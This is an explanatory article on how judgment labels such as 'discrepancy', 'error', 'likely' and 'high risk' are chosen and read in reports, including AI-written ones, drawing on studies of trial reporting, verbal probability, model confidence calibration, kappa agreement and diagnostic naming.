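# Labels and judgment in AI-written reports: how words such as "error", "concern", "likely" and "severe" are chosen and read

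## What does a label add to the facts in a report?

A label is a word or short phrase that classifies something in a report. For example, a doctor might call a lump "probably benign", a security analyst might call a software flaw "critical", and a referee might call a figure in a paper an "error". Readers often act on the label without checking the facts behind it. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write and review many such reports, including medical summaries, security findings, checks of scientific papers and the safety assessments that AI developers publish. Researchers study how readers understand the labels in these reports, how consistently models apply them, and how to check whether a finding deserved its label. Much of this research draws on medicine, auditing and linguistics, where people had the same trouble with human reports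 long before.

In an invented example, a model reviews the report of a drug trial and sees 412 patients in the text and 421 in a table. The finding is what the model observed, namely the two numbers and where they appear, and someone else can check it. The model then has to choose a word for the finding. "Discrepancy", "concern", "error" and "misreporting" would all fit into the same sentence, but they make quite different claims.

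### Four words for two numbers

The label "discrepancy" adds the least to the facts. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, Cole, Nowbar and colleagues (2015) searched 100 published trial reports for discrepancies, which they defined as mathematically or logically contradictory statements. One report gave a total of 15 patients but listed groups of five, five and six, which add up to 16. The researchers did not try to establish how any contradiction arose, and wrote that they could not place it on the "spectrum from innocent administrative error to intentional fabrication".

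Even the word "discrepancy" needs justification. The numbers 412 and 421 contradict each other only if both count the same people. If 421 patients entered the trial and 412 finished it, nothing is wrong, and a footnote may explain the difference. The label also presupposes that the numbers ought to match, and philosophers dispute whether any label can be wholly neutral. Cole and colleagues accepted a discrepancy only when all four of their scientists agreed that the trial report offered no viable explanation. By that test, 42 of the 50 retracted reports contained at least one discrepancy, but so did 24 of the 50 unretracted reports. A discrepancy is therefore some evidence of deeper trouble, but fairly weak evidence on its own.

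A reviewer who writes "concern" claims that the mismatch is a reason to worry about something the numbers do not show, such as whether the trial's data are real. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for researchers who pool many trials to judge a treatment. Two of its 21 checks cover discrepancies between text and tables and unexplained inconsistencies in patient numbers, so the 412/421 mismatch could trigger both. The reviewer then chooses between "no concerns", "some concerns" and "serious concerns", and no fixed number of failed checks determines the choice. A trial with "some concerns" stays in the pool while the researchers test whether it changes the result, but they should drop a trial with "serious concerns". Wilkinson and colleagues stress that a concern is not an accusation of misconduct, since they cannot generally rule out honest mistakes.

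"Error" implies more. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, argues that calling a radiologist's reading an error implies that the correct reading is beyond dispute and that the radiologist should have reached it. He says many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion between conscientious doctors, and that "discrepancy" describes them better. In the drug trial, "error" would imply that at least one number is wrong, that the innocent explanation about patients leaving early doesn't hold, and that whoever prepared the report fell short of a standard they could have met.

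An error does not imply that anyone was careless. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that the test of negligence is whether a doctor used reasonable skill and care, and that a careful radiologist will still miss things. The numbers 412 and 421 differ only in the order of their last two digits, which is the kind of slip a tired, honest typist makes. So "error" may well be the right word here, but the reader learns almost nothing from it about anyone's conduct.

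The label "misreporting" adds an accusation to the facts, because it describes an act that someone must have committed. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* uses the word in its title, but its tables list "discrepancies" between published trials and their entries in a public registry. These include one trial with results swapped between two groups of patients, and 179 trials whose registry entry lacked a p-value (a standard measure of statistical surprise), a description of the statistical method, or both. Whether such an omission is misreporting depends on whether a rule required the researchers to provide the missing information. Cole and colleagues are generally careful, but at one point they too equate a discrepancy with a mistake, writing of "discrepancies (errors)".

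### The parts of a judgment

To get from a finding to a label, someone weighs evidence against a standard and chooses one word over another. Government auditors have a routine for breaking such judgments into parts. The US Government Accountability Office's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, part of its standards, calls for auditors to develop the criteria, condition, cause and effect of a finding, to the extent these are relevant to the audit. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training text, explains the terms. The condition is the situation that exists, and the criteria are what is required, desired or achievable. The cause explains the gap between the two, and the effect is what results or could result from that gap.

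A mismatch between two numbers is only a condition. To call it an "error", a reviewer also needs a criterion. Calling it "misreporting" requires knowing the cause, because the word blames whoever did the reporting, and calling it "serious" requires knowing the effect. A model that has read only one paragraph and one table may not know the criterion, the cause or the effect.

For labels in general it helps to split the work slightly differently, and to keep the evidence and the threshold apart from the rest.

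| Part | In the drug-trial case |
|---|---|
| Finding | 412 patients in the text, 421 in the table |
| Evidence | Both passages, the table's footnotes, the trial's registry entry, any reply from its authors |
| Criterion | Two counts of the same group of patients must be equal |
| Threshold | Any unexplained difference, or only one big enough to change the trial's result |
| Label | "Discrepancy", "concern", "error" or "misreporting" |

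The threshold for flagging a difference is the easiest part to overlook. A reviewer who flags every unexplained difference will flag this one of nine patients, about 2% of the trial. A reviewer who flags only differences that change the result has to redo the analysis first. The two may agree on everything else in the table.

Every threshold also involves a trade-off. Cole and colleagues calculated that treating three or more discrepancies as the sign of a retracted paper would catch 70% of the retracted reports but also flag about a third of the others. A stricter rule would flag fewer sound papers but miss more bad ones, so choosing a rule requires a judgment about which mistake does more harm. Cole and colleagues advised against treating any number of discrepancies as an absolute cut-off.

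### Probability, severity and fault

Different labels add different kinds of information. Probability words, such as "possible" or "very likely", indicate how probable something is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a view, held by some linguists, that a sentence with such a word is true when the event's probability exceeds a certain threshold. Severity labels, such as "low" or "critical", indicate how bad something is or could be. Fault labels, such as "error" or "violation", state or imply that something was done wrong.

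How likely an explanation is, how serious its effect would be and how much fault it implies are separate judgments. A careful reviewer who finds nine extra patients in a count could think it very likely that a typist swapped two digits, with a trivial effect and only minor fault, and also think it improbable that someone invented the patients, which would be grave and a fault of the worst sort.

The phrase "serious concern" combines separate questions. "Concern" suggests fault, and "serious" might describe either the harm that false data would do or the strength of the grounds for thinking them false. One reviewer could use the phrase for a trial that almost certainly contains an honest mistake that invalidates the results, and another for a trial with a one-in-five chance of fabrication. The first case calls for a correction and the second for an investigation, but a reader who sees only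 the phrase cannot tell which case the reviewer meant.

### How a model arrives at a word

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, then picks one and repeats. Those probabilities come from training on vast amounts of human writing. Human reviewers often write "error" after describing two numbers that disagree, so a model may produce the word just because it is a likely continuation. A model can also look for a footnote that explains the difference, write down a criterion for "error" and check the numbers against it before choosing the word, and many current models do write out long reasoning first. But the basic procedure doesn't require this, and the finished sentence can look the same either way.

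When a researcher asks a model how sure it is of an answer, the confidence it states can differ from what its internal probabilities indicate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), stated confidence at or near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of the models' own token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence did.

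Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, got more reassuring results from three open models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They examined the model's internal state at the line break just after an answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. When they transplanted that state from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The state also accounted for differences in stated confidence that the token probabilities could not explain. So a model can evaluate its own answer without being asked, and its stated confidence can draw on that evaluation.

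Neither result supports a general conclusion about fluent labels. The models are far smaller than the strongest commercial ones, and the Gemma experiments used factual and mathematical questions with known answers. Choosing between "error" and "concern" also requires a criterion, which a model can lack even if it correctly assigns high confidence to the claim that 412 differs from 421.

### Checking confidence: calibration

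Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its statements turn out true. Under the standard definition, given by Ulmer and colleagues, a calibrated model that states a confidence of 0.45 is right 45 times out of 100 on average. Suppose a model flags 20 pairs of numbers and states each time that it is 90% sure both are counts of the same patients. If the trials' authors confirm 18 of the 20, the model is well calibrated at that level. If they confirm only 12, or 60%, it is overconfident.

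Good calibration alone is not very useful. A model that is right 60% of the time and states "60%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues report an average gap of 12 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. Gemma's score for separation was 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

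Both measures need a set of correct answers. Someone with the trial's raw data can check whether 412 and 421 count the same people. To check whether "error" was a better word than "concern", they would also need written criteria for each word.

### Checking consistency: Cohen's kappa

Even without an answer key, a researcher can check whether a model labels findings consistently. Suppose a model labels the same 100 findings in two separate runs. It writes "error" both times for 40 of them and "concern" both times for 30. Of the other 30, 15 change from "error" to "concern" and 15 change from "concern" to "error". Run-to-run agreement is therefore 70%.

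Some of that would happen by luck. In each run the model wrote "error" 55 times and "concern" 45 times. Two unrelated runs with those habits would both come up "error" with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, and both "concern" with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, which makes a chance agreement of 50.5%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room the model filled:

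κ = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would give.

Statisticians have their own labels for a kappa of 0.39, but they set different thresholds. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) called anything from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", and admitted that their divisions were "clearly arbitrary". McHugh, in a 2012 guide for medical researchers, calls any kappa below 0.60 inadequate.

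Kappa also depends on how often each label is used. If the model had written "error" in both runs for 65 findings and "concern" in both for only 5, with the same 30 splits, raw agreement would still be 70%, but kappa would fall to about 0.06, because two runs that use "error" so often would frequently agree by chance. McHugh questions this correction for chance, which treats raters as if they guessed independently on every item, and advises researchers to report percent agreement alongside kappa. That advice seems right for models too. Neither figure shows that a label is correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every run.

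Human reviewers do not set a very high standard of consistency. Brady describes a study in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic scans. They differed in some major way from a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases, and from their own in 32%. In an example used by Landis and Koch, two neurologists sorted the same 149 patient records into "certain", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful" multiple sclerosis. They agreed on 64 patients, for a kappa of 0.208. One wrote "certain" 84 times and the other 44 times. When Landis and Koch counted neighbouring categories as agreement, kappa rose to 0.596. Much of the disagreement was therefore about the boundaries between neighbouring categories.

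## How do readers interpret words such as "likely" and "possible"?

People who use the same word for a probability can disagree about how likely the event is without noticing. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had thought it meant much lower odds.

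Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had meant by the phrase. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20, so some thought an attack improbable and others expected one, even though all of them had worked on the text and agreed to the wording. Kent writes that this shook him perhaps more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. It was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether its members had spent five months agreeing only on words. According to the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy readers in a survey agreed within 10 percentage points on the odds the phrase expressed.

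### Steady averages, scattered readers

Kent's story involves a few people and one phrase, but researchers have since asked many groups of people to turn probability words into numbers. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) gathered the results of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly from study to study, even though the studies differed in their questions, instructions and context. Mosteller and Youtz thought that people might agree on fixed meanings for the expressions.

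They also found that, as a rough rule, adding "very" to a word moves its average half of the remaining distance to 0% or 100%. If "likely" means 72%, "very likely" should mean about 86%. In an earlier study, *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found that "probable" and "likely" were interchangeable, and that "likely" was closer to 50% than "unlikely" was.

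The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. Kent had already described two uses. In the strict sense, something is possible if it is neither certain nor impossible, so the word doesn't indicate how likely it is. Kent wanted analysts to reserve it for important events whose chances they could not estimate, and never to add an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct". He conceded that in everyday speech "possible" also means a fairly low probability, perhaps anything below 40, 30 or 20%. If readers split in this way, the average of their interpretations may describe neither group.

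*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) is a more recent and more worrying summary for medicine. It reviews 33 studies of how people without medical training respond to such words. In 24 of the studies, researchers asked participants for numbers. For several words, the table gives the pooled average, the lowest and highest sample averages, and the lowest and highest individual answers.

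| Word | Pooled average | Sample averages | Individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Possible | 43% | 37–62% | no data |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| Likely | 72% | 66–94% | no data |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The averages fit the older work well. "Probable" and "likely" have nearly the same average, and "very likely" averages 84%, close to the 86% that the rule for "very" predicts. But one person took "rare" to mean 80%, and another took "very likely" to mean 20%. The individual ranges come from only four studies, and a single careless participant can set either end of a range, so they exaggerate how much typical readers differ. Still, Andreadis and colleagues conclude that patients given only words may not distinguish between events of very different likelihood.

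Mosteller and Youtz looked mainly at group averages, so they could be fairly optimistic about the same kind of data that alarmed Andreadis and colleagues. But a report is read by a particular doctor, patient or editor, whose interpretation may be far from the average. Even the average can be far from what the writer intended. European drug labels use "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, while the average layperson in the review took it to mean about 1 in 10.

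### One reader's range

A word can also be vague to a single reader. Someone who reads "likely" may accept any probability from 60% to 90% but think 75% fits better than 60%. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a way to measure this. For each probability, the researcher establishes how well the reader thinks the word fits, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The resulting curve is called a membership function.

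Suppose that for "likely" a reader gives 70% and 80% a score of 1, gives 60% and 90% a score of 0.5, and rejects every other multiple of ten. One way to reduce the curve to a single number is to average the probabilities, weighted by their scores:

(0.5 × 60 + 1 × 70 + 1 × 80 + 0.5 × 90) / (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) = 75

This reader's "likely" covers a range of probabilities centred on 75%. In one experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, the typical reader's range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 points wide for "possible". "Possible" is a poor word because people disagree about what it means and each of them also finds it vague.

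The judgments behind the curves are stable over time, so a reader can understand a word quite consistently. The curves differ between readers in position, width and even shape. In one study, 67% of the curves for "unlikely" peaked somewhere in the middle, while 25% only fell as the probability rose, so the word fitted best near zero for those readers. A writer can learn what "unlikely" means to a reader they know well, but can't assume that the next reader understands it the same way.

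People use probability words less consistently when they choose the words themselves. Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten showed 20 people wheels of chance with 11 different probabilities and let them describe the odds in their own words. The participants used 111 distinct phrases. In about half the cases, the probabilities a phrase described varied more within one person's answers than between people. Wallsten and Budescu also report that recipients of a verbal forecast generally placed it closer to 50% than the forecaster had intended. Readers may therefore take "very likely" or "very unlikely" as less extreme than the writer meant.

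### How common the event is

Readers also adjust their interpretation of a word to the base rate of the event it describes, which is how often events of that kind generally happen. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) gave professional weather forecasters a set of medical statements. On average, the forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% when the statement was about an ankle twisted in a soccer game being sprained rather than broken, and 18% when it was about severe, life-threatening effects from a flu shot.

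Forecasters were a clever choice of subjects because the US National Weather Service let them use "chance" of rain only for probabilities of 30, 40 or 50%. They used this definition at work but did not apply it when they read the same word in a medical context. Wallsten and Budescu wrote, "This strongly suggests that meanings cannot be legislated!" That goes a little far, since the experiment tested only whether the definition carried over to another field.

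In a second experiment, students judged pairs of forecasts that differed only in the base rate. They took "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains to mean a higher probability in December than in October. Their answers looked like some kind of average of the word's usual meaning and the base rate. Their readings of neutral and high-probability words, such as "possible" and "usually", shifted a lot with the base rate, while their readings of low-probability words, such as "rarely", shifted much less.

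This habit is sensible if the writer has looked only at the evidence in one case and the reader knows how rare the event is. But if the writer has already taken that rarity into account, the reader counts the base rate twice. In the trial with 412 patients in the text and 421 in the table, a reviewer might write that it is "possible" that someone invented the data. A reader who thinks fraud is common will probably take this as a much stronger warning than one who thinks it almost never happens. Neither can tell from the sentence whether the reviewer's "possible" already includes an estimate of how common fraud is.

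### How bad the event is

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that the seriousness of an event also affects how people interpret these words. In one of their experiments, described by Patt and Schrag in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people had to say what probability their doctor had in mind when speaking of, for example, a "slight chance" of warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer. On average, they took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the condition was more severe. Weber and Hilton suggested a "worry effect", in which a severe event draws attention to higher probabilities.

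However, severe illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of severity from that of the base rate. Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), avoided this by choosing insomnia and deafness, which each affected about 4% of the French population in a year. They asked French adults to imagine their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from one of these conditions soon, and to rate how well each of ten percentages fitted what the doctor thought. The analysis covered the 810 people who considered deafness the worse news. The best-fitting probability averaged 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness.

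Bonnefon and Villejoubert attributed the difference between deafness and insomnia to politeness. People soften bad news, and listeners know this, so a patient who hears "possibly deaf" may conclude that the doctor is fairly sure and is trying to be kind. The participants' answers fit this explanation well. Sixty percent thought the doctor said "possibly" about deafness out of tact, compared with 17% for insomnia. Those who saw tact took "possibly" to mean an average probability of 74% for deafness and 71% for insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases, the difference vanished, with averages of 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

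This is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't establish causation, because the experiment did not assign people to see tact or doubt. Someone who already believed that deafness was coming might have decided afterwards that the doctor was being tactful. Experiments on speakers support at least part of the explanation. In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, Juanchich and Sirota (2013) asked people to communicate a probability by choosing from a list of phrases, and those who aimed to be polite generally conveyed a lower risk than those who aimed to inform. A patient may therefore be right to revise a doctor's "possibly" upwards. Doctors can also choose their words for selfish reasons. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* also covers speakers who want to avoid the embarrassment of missing a diagnosis.

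The severity effect is less certain than the deafness result suggests. Wallsten and Budescu mention a study in which cancer patients responded similarly to verbal descriptions of the risk of death and the risk of illness from a blood transfusion. In the pooled data of Andreadis and colleagues, the effect is reversed, with severe events given lower probabilities than mild ones. A "rare" severe event averaged 10% and a "rare" mild one 14%, while a "common" severe event averaged 43% and a "common" mild one 50%. Perhaps readers assumed that severe side effects are less frequent, and this affected their estimates more than worry did. The reversal is weak evidence, because each average rests on only three studies and the intervals around them overlap. Severity can change how people read a probability word, but it may not always raise the number they assign to it.

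The politeness explanation also depends on readers thinking that the writer might want to spare someone's feelings. Readers who know that software wrote the report may not think so, and if they don't, the explanation predicts a smaller effect.

### Which outcome the phrase brings to mind

The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen has argued since the 1980s that two phrases can express the same probability without being interchangeable. In a lecture, Teigen (2025) describes asking people to complete a sentence about the sum it was "possible" to win in a lottery, and 80% wrote $1000. When the sentence said it was "almost impossible" to win a certain sum, they wrote $1000 again. People used both phrases for the same improbable prize, but "possible" draws attention to winning and "almost impossible" to not winning. Teigen calls this property directionality.

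A simple way to test how people interpret these words is to ask them to continue a sentence with "because". People who read that it is "possible" that a tennis player will win give reasons why she might, such as her skill, while people who read that it is "uncertain" give reasons why she might not, such as the strength of her opponent. This happens even when both groups have about the same probability in mind.

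*The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) showed that people's advice depends on whether a phrase emphasizes that an outcome might happen or that it might not. Participants read about a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all said they would advise her to try it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when it was "quite uncertain" that it would, even though people took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30 to 35%. Of the participants given a number instead of a phrase, 58% recommended the treatment.

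The writer may not intend any advice. People often choose between a positive and a negative phrase by comparing the chance with what they or others believed before. In a 2010 experiment by Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert, people typically described an event with a 60% chance as "probable" if the chance had risen from 30%, but "not certain" if it had fallen from 90%. A reader who never saw the earlier estimate notices only that the phrase is encouraging or discouraging. Kent seems to have recognized this danger with "unlikely". He warned policymakers that if an estimate called it unlikely that Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, there was still about a one-in-four chance that he would try.

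Whether a phrase is positive or negative also matters when a reader combines several opinions. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) discusses an experiment by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which two advisers forecast whether a stock would rise. When both gave a 60 to 69% chance, most people settled on 60 to 69%. When both said that a rise was "rather likely", people tended to conclude that it was "quite likely". In a follow-up, Teigen found that people drew a stronger conclusion in this way only when the phrase was positive. They thought a rise less probable after hearing from two advisers that it was "not completely certain" than after hearing this from one.

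Which of these readers is reasoning badly depends on where the advisers got their evidence. If their evidence is independent, their agreement should raise confidence, and the people who repeated the number were too cautious, but if both relied on the same data, the second opinion adds little. A report in which two reviewers each call fabrication "likely" could leave its reader surer than one in which both write "65%", even though the evidence is the same.

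### Why people still write words

People tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. In a survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu describe, 65% preferred to express uncertainty in words, and 70% preferred to receive it in numbers. About a third had both preferences, and hardly anyone preferred to give numbers and receive words. Medicine has a similar mismatch. In 10 of the 12 samples that Andreadis and colleagues examined, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. But in a survey they cite, family doctors used numbers or graphics to explain the risk of heart disease in only 27% of visits.

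The students who favoured words found them easier, more natural and more personal. A better reason to use words is that they can show how rough an estimate is. A doctor may have good grounds for thinking a diagnosis more probable than not, but none for choosing 65% over 75%. "Likely" conveys that vagueness, whereas "70%" can suggest a calculation that nobody made. A range such as "60 to 80%" shows both the estimate and how rough it is, but not which part of the range the doctor favours.

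Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", wanted to keep expressions such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" for cases where the evidence could not support even "probably". Kent thought this let them suggest odds without being answerable for them. He was largely right, because if an analyst writes that an attack "may well" come, no outcome can prove the analyst wrong. But Kent admitted that the poets had a strong point about readers, many of whom would miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

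Replacing a word with a number also removes the advice the word implied. Marianne's friends were far more divided when they were given only a percentage. Losing the advice is a drawback if the writer meant to recommend something, but it helps writers who are supposed to report the odds and leave the decision to someone else, as a reviewer checking a clinical trial usually is.

People may interpret even a numeric probability differently. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, gave people experts' numeric forecasts and asked how certain the events seemed, using scales without numbers. The answers still changed with the context. Part of the effect came from how typical the event seemed in its setting, regardless of how often people thought it happened. Two readers of "70%" will agree on what the writer wrote and can later count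 how often such forecasts come true, but they may still feel quite differently about whether to act on it.

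## How do readers respond to words for severity and fault?

Researchers test labels such as "cancer" or "error" by changing the word, keeping the facts the same and seeing whether people decide differently. They can't ask readers what percentage these words mean, as they can with "likely". Much of the research on these labels concerns the names of diseases.

### The same condition under three names

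Ductal carcinoma in situ is a condition in which abnormal cells grow inside a milk duct of the breast but have not spread beyond it. Some cases would never cause harm, and several expert groups want to stop calling low-risk conditions of this kind cancer. The ASCO Post's *Description of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ Affects Reported Treatment Preferences* describes an experiment by Omer and colleagues (2013), who asked 394 healthy women to choose between surgery, medication and active surveillance (regular checks instead of immediate treatment). Each woman read three scenarios in which only the name of the condition changed, while the treatments and the chances of invasive cancer and death stayed the same.

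| Name of the condition | Surgery | Medication | Active surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Noninvasive breast cancer" | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| "Breast lesion" | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| "Abnormal cells" | 31% | 21% | 48% |

At least 62 women must have chosen surgery when the condition was called "cancer" and something else when it was called "abnormal cells". But every woman saw all three names, so she could notice what had changed and guess what the researchers were looking for.

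*Words do matter* (Nickel, Barratt and colleagues, 2017) reviews seven naming studies. One of them, by McCaffery and colleagues (2015), separates first reactions from later ones. Of the women who first read "abnormal cells", 33% preferred treatment to watchful waiting, compared with 40% of those who first read "pre-invasive breast cancer cells". Chance could easily explain that difference. The researchers then switched the names. Among women who went from "abnormal cells" to "cancer", 18% changed their preference to treatment and only 6% changed to waiting. Among those who went the other way, about as many changed in each direction, so removing the word "cancer" did not push women back towards waiting. If fault labels work the same way, a reviewer who corrects "misreporting" to "discrepancy" may not undo the first word's effect on readers.

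*Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* (Xanthos, 2026) discusses an experiment with 550 Australian adults in which the name of a thyroid condition also had less effect on first reactions. Across all the scenarios, 20% chose to have the whole thyroid removed when the condition was called "papillary thyroid cancer", compared with about 11% when it was called "papillary lesion" or "abnormal cells". When the researchers counted only the first name each person read, and either type of surgery, the figures were 32% for "papillary thyroid cancer", 24% for "papillary lesion" and 27% for "abnormal cells", and the differences from "cancer" were inconclusive. Xanthos warns against using the larger gap, from all the scenarios, to predict how many operations a new name would prevent.

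The clearest result from people who saw only one name is about back pain. In *Effect of diagnostic labelling on management intentions for non-specific low back pain*, O'Keeffe, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) gave 1,375 people the same story about a sore back and the same reassurance that nothing serious was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 10, people told they had an "episode of back pain" or a "lumbar sprain" rated their need for a scan at 4.2 on average. The average was 5.7 for a "disc bulge" or "degeneration" and 6.0 for "arthritis". The differences were larger among people who had back pain at the time and had sought care for it. However, each name came with its own explanation, so the names may not explain all of the difference.

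Some labels also made people disregard evidence that a treatment or test was poor. In an experiment that Nickel and colleagues review, Scherer and colleagues asked 175 parents to imagine that their baby had reflux. Parents who heard no disease name lost interest in a medicine when they learned that it probably didn't work. Parents who heard "gastro-oesophageal reflux disease" still wanted it. A second experiment found a similar pattern with antibiotics for "pink eye" and for an "eye infection". In a third, young women who read "polycystic ovary syndrome" still wanted an ultrasound after learning that it was unreliable, while those who read "hormonal imbalance" became less keen. That difference disappeared once the women had read about overdiagnosis, the detection of conditions that would never have caused trouble. The right explanation can therefore counteract a label, but telling people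 that a treatment or test is poor may not be enough.

All seven studies used imaginary situations. Nickel and colleagues suspect that real patients would react more strongly because they are more anxious, which is plausible but untested. They also cite real-life research in which people given the label "hypertension" reported more illness and missed more work than people given no label. The labelled people may have reacted to the news of a diagnosis rather than to the word.

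### "High risk" in court

Courts often have to decide what to do with an offender described to them as "high risk". *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* (Hilton, Carter and colleagues, 2008) found that even specialists, in this case 60 forensic clinicians, disagreed about what such terms mean. The clinicians' verbal estimates for one group of violent offenders also changed when they compared it with another group.

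The term "high" can also correspond to different percentages within a single assessment tool. The Static-99R scores a sexual offender's risk of committing another sexual offence. According to Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, a score of 6 puts a man in the "High" category. In the tool's highest-risk comparison group, 31.2% of men with that score were rearrested for a sexual offence within five years. In the routine group, which the tool's workbook recommends for most evaluations, the estimated rate is 14.7%.

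The same article summarizes an experiment by Varela and colleagues (2014) with 211 people called for jury duty. They read about an offender with a risk score of either 1 or 6. One group read that his risk was "Low" or "High", a second that 9.4% or 31.2% of men with his score were rearrested, and a third that his rate was three-fourths or 2.91 times that of the typical sex offender. Only the group that read a category rated the high scorer as significantly riskier than the low scorer. The group that read rearrest rates rated the two almost the same, although one rate was more than three times the other.

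Categories helped jurors see a real difference in risk, but this does not necessarily mean that categories communicate risk better than numbers. They helped mainly by raising jurors' ratings of the high scorer, and jurors already had high expectations of reoffending. Across all the conditions, 95% thought the man would commit another sex offence within five years. Of those who read that the low scorer's rate was three-fourths of the typical offender's, almost 80% still said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. A label may make such readers more responsive to differences in risk without making their judgments more accurate. Varela and colleagues also warn that a category can implicitly recommend a course of action to the court, when the expert's job is to provide facts.

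Hilton and colleagues found no such effect on decisions when they added verbal terms to numerical probabilities. Their clinicians all had the number, whereas Varela's jurors got a category instead of a rate. Clinicians presumably also have more practice with such numbers. A label probably has less influence on readers who have the figure and know how to use it.

The form of a number can affect the decision. *Communicating Violence Risk* recounts that clinicians were more likely to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like him would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely". One explanation is that 20 violent patients are easier to picture than a percentage.

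### "Smashed", "accident" and "error"

In the best-known experiment on a loaded word, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. The question used a different verb for each of five groups of nine. Average estimates ranged from 31.8 miles per hour for "contacted" to 40.8 for "smashed", with 34.0 for "hit". The actual speed made little difference to the estimates, which averaged 37.7 miles per hour for a crash at 20 and 36.1 for one at 40.

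In a second experiment, 150 students watched a different film, and a week later Loftus and Palmer asked whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not estimated the speed. According to Zwaan's *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Loftus now recalls that the students may have heard glass breaking. If so, the sound and the verb together may have led some of them to report broken glass.

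The effect on speed estimates has not replicated well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, list several failed replications, and their own experiments with 1,204 people found no overall difference between "smashed" and "hit", or even between "smashed" and "contacted". Zwaan and colleagues are preparing a much larger replication in about 20 languages. The broader finding that false information can distort memory is better supported. *The misinformation effect* (2026) confirmed it, although part of the effect came from participants responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

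A side task in the study by Holmes and colleagues may matter more for written reports than the failed replication. They asked participants what they would infer if a friend used each verb to describe a different crash, which the participants had not seen. In the second experiment, "smashed" implied an average of 59 miles per hour and "contacted" only 18. People largely ignored the verb when they had watched the crash, but relied on it heavily when they had no other information. Participants rated all the verbs together, which probably exaggerated the differences. Still, someone who reads that a trial contains an "error", without seeing the two patient counts, is in a similar position, with little besides the word to judge from.

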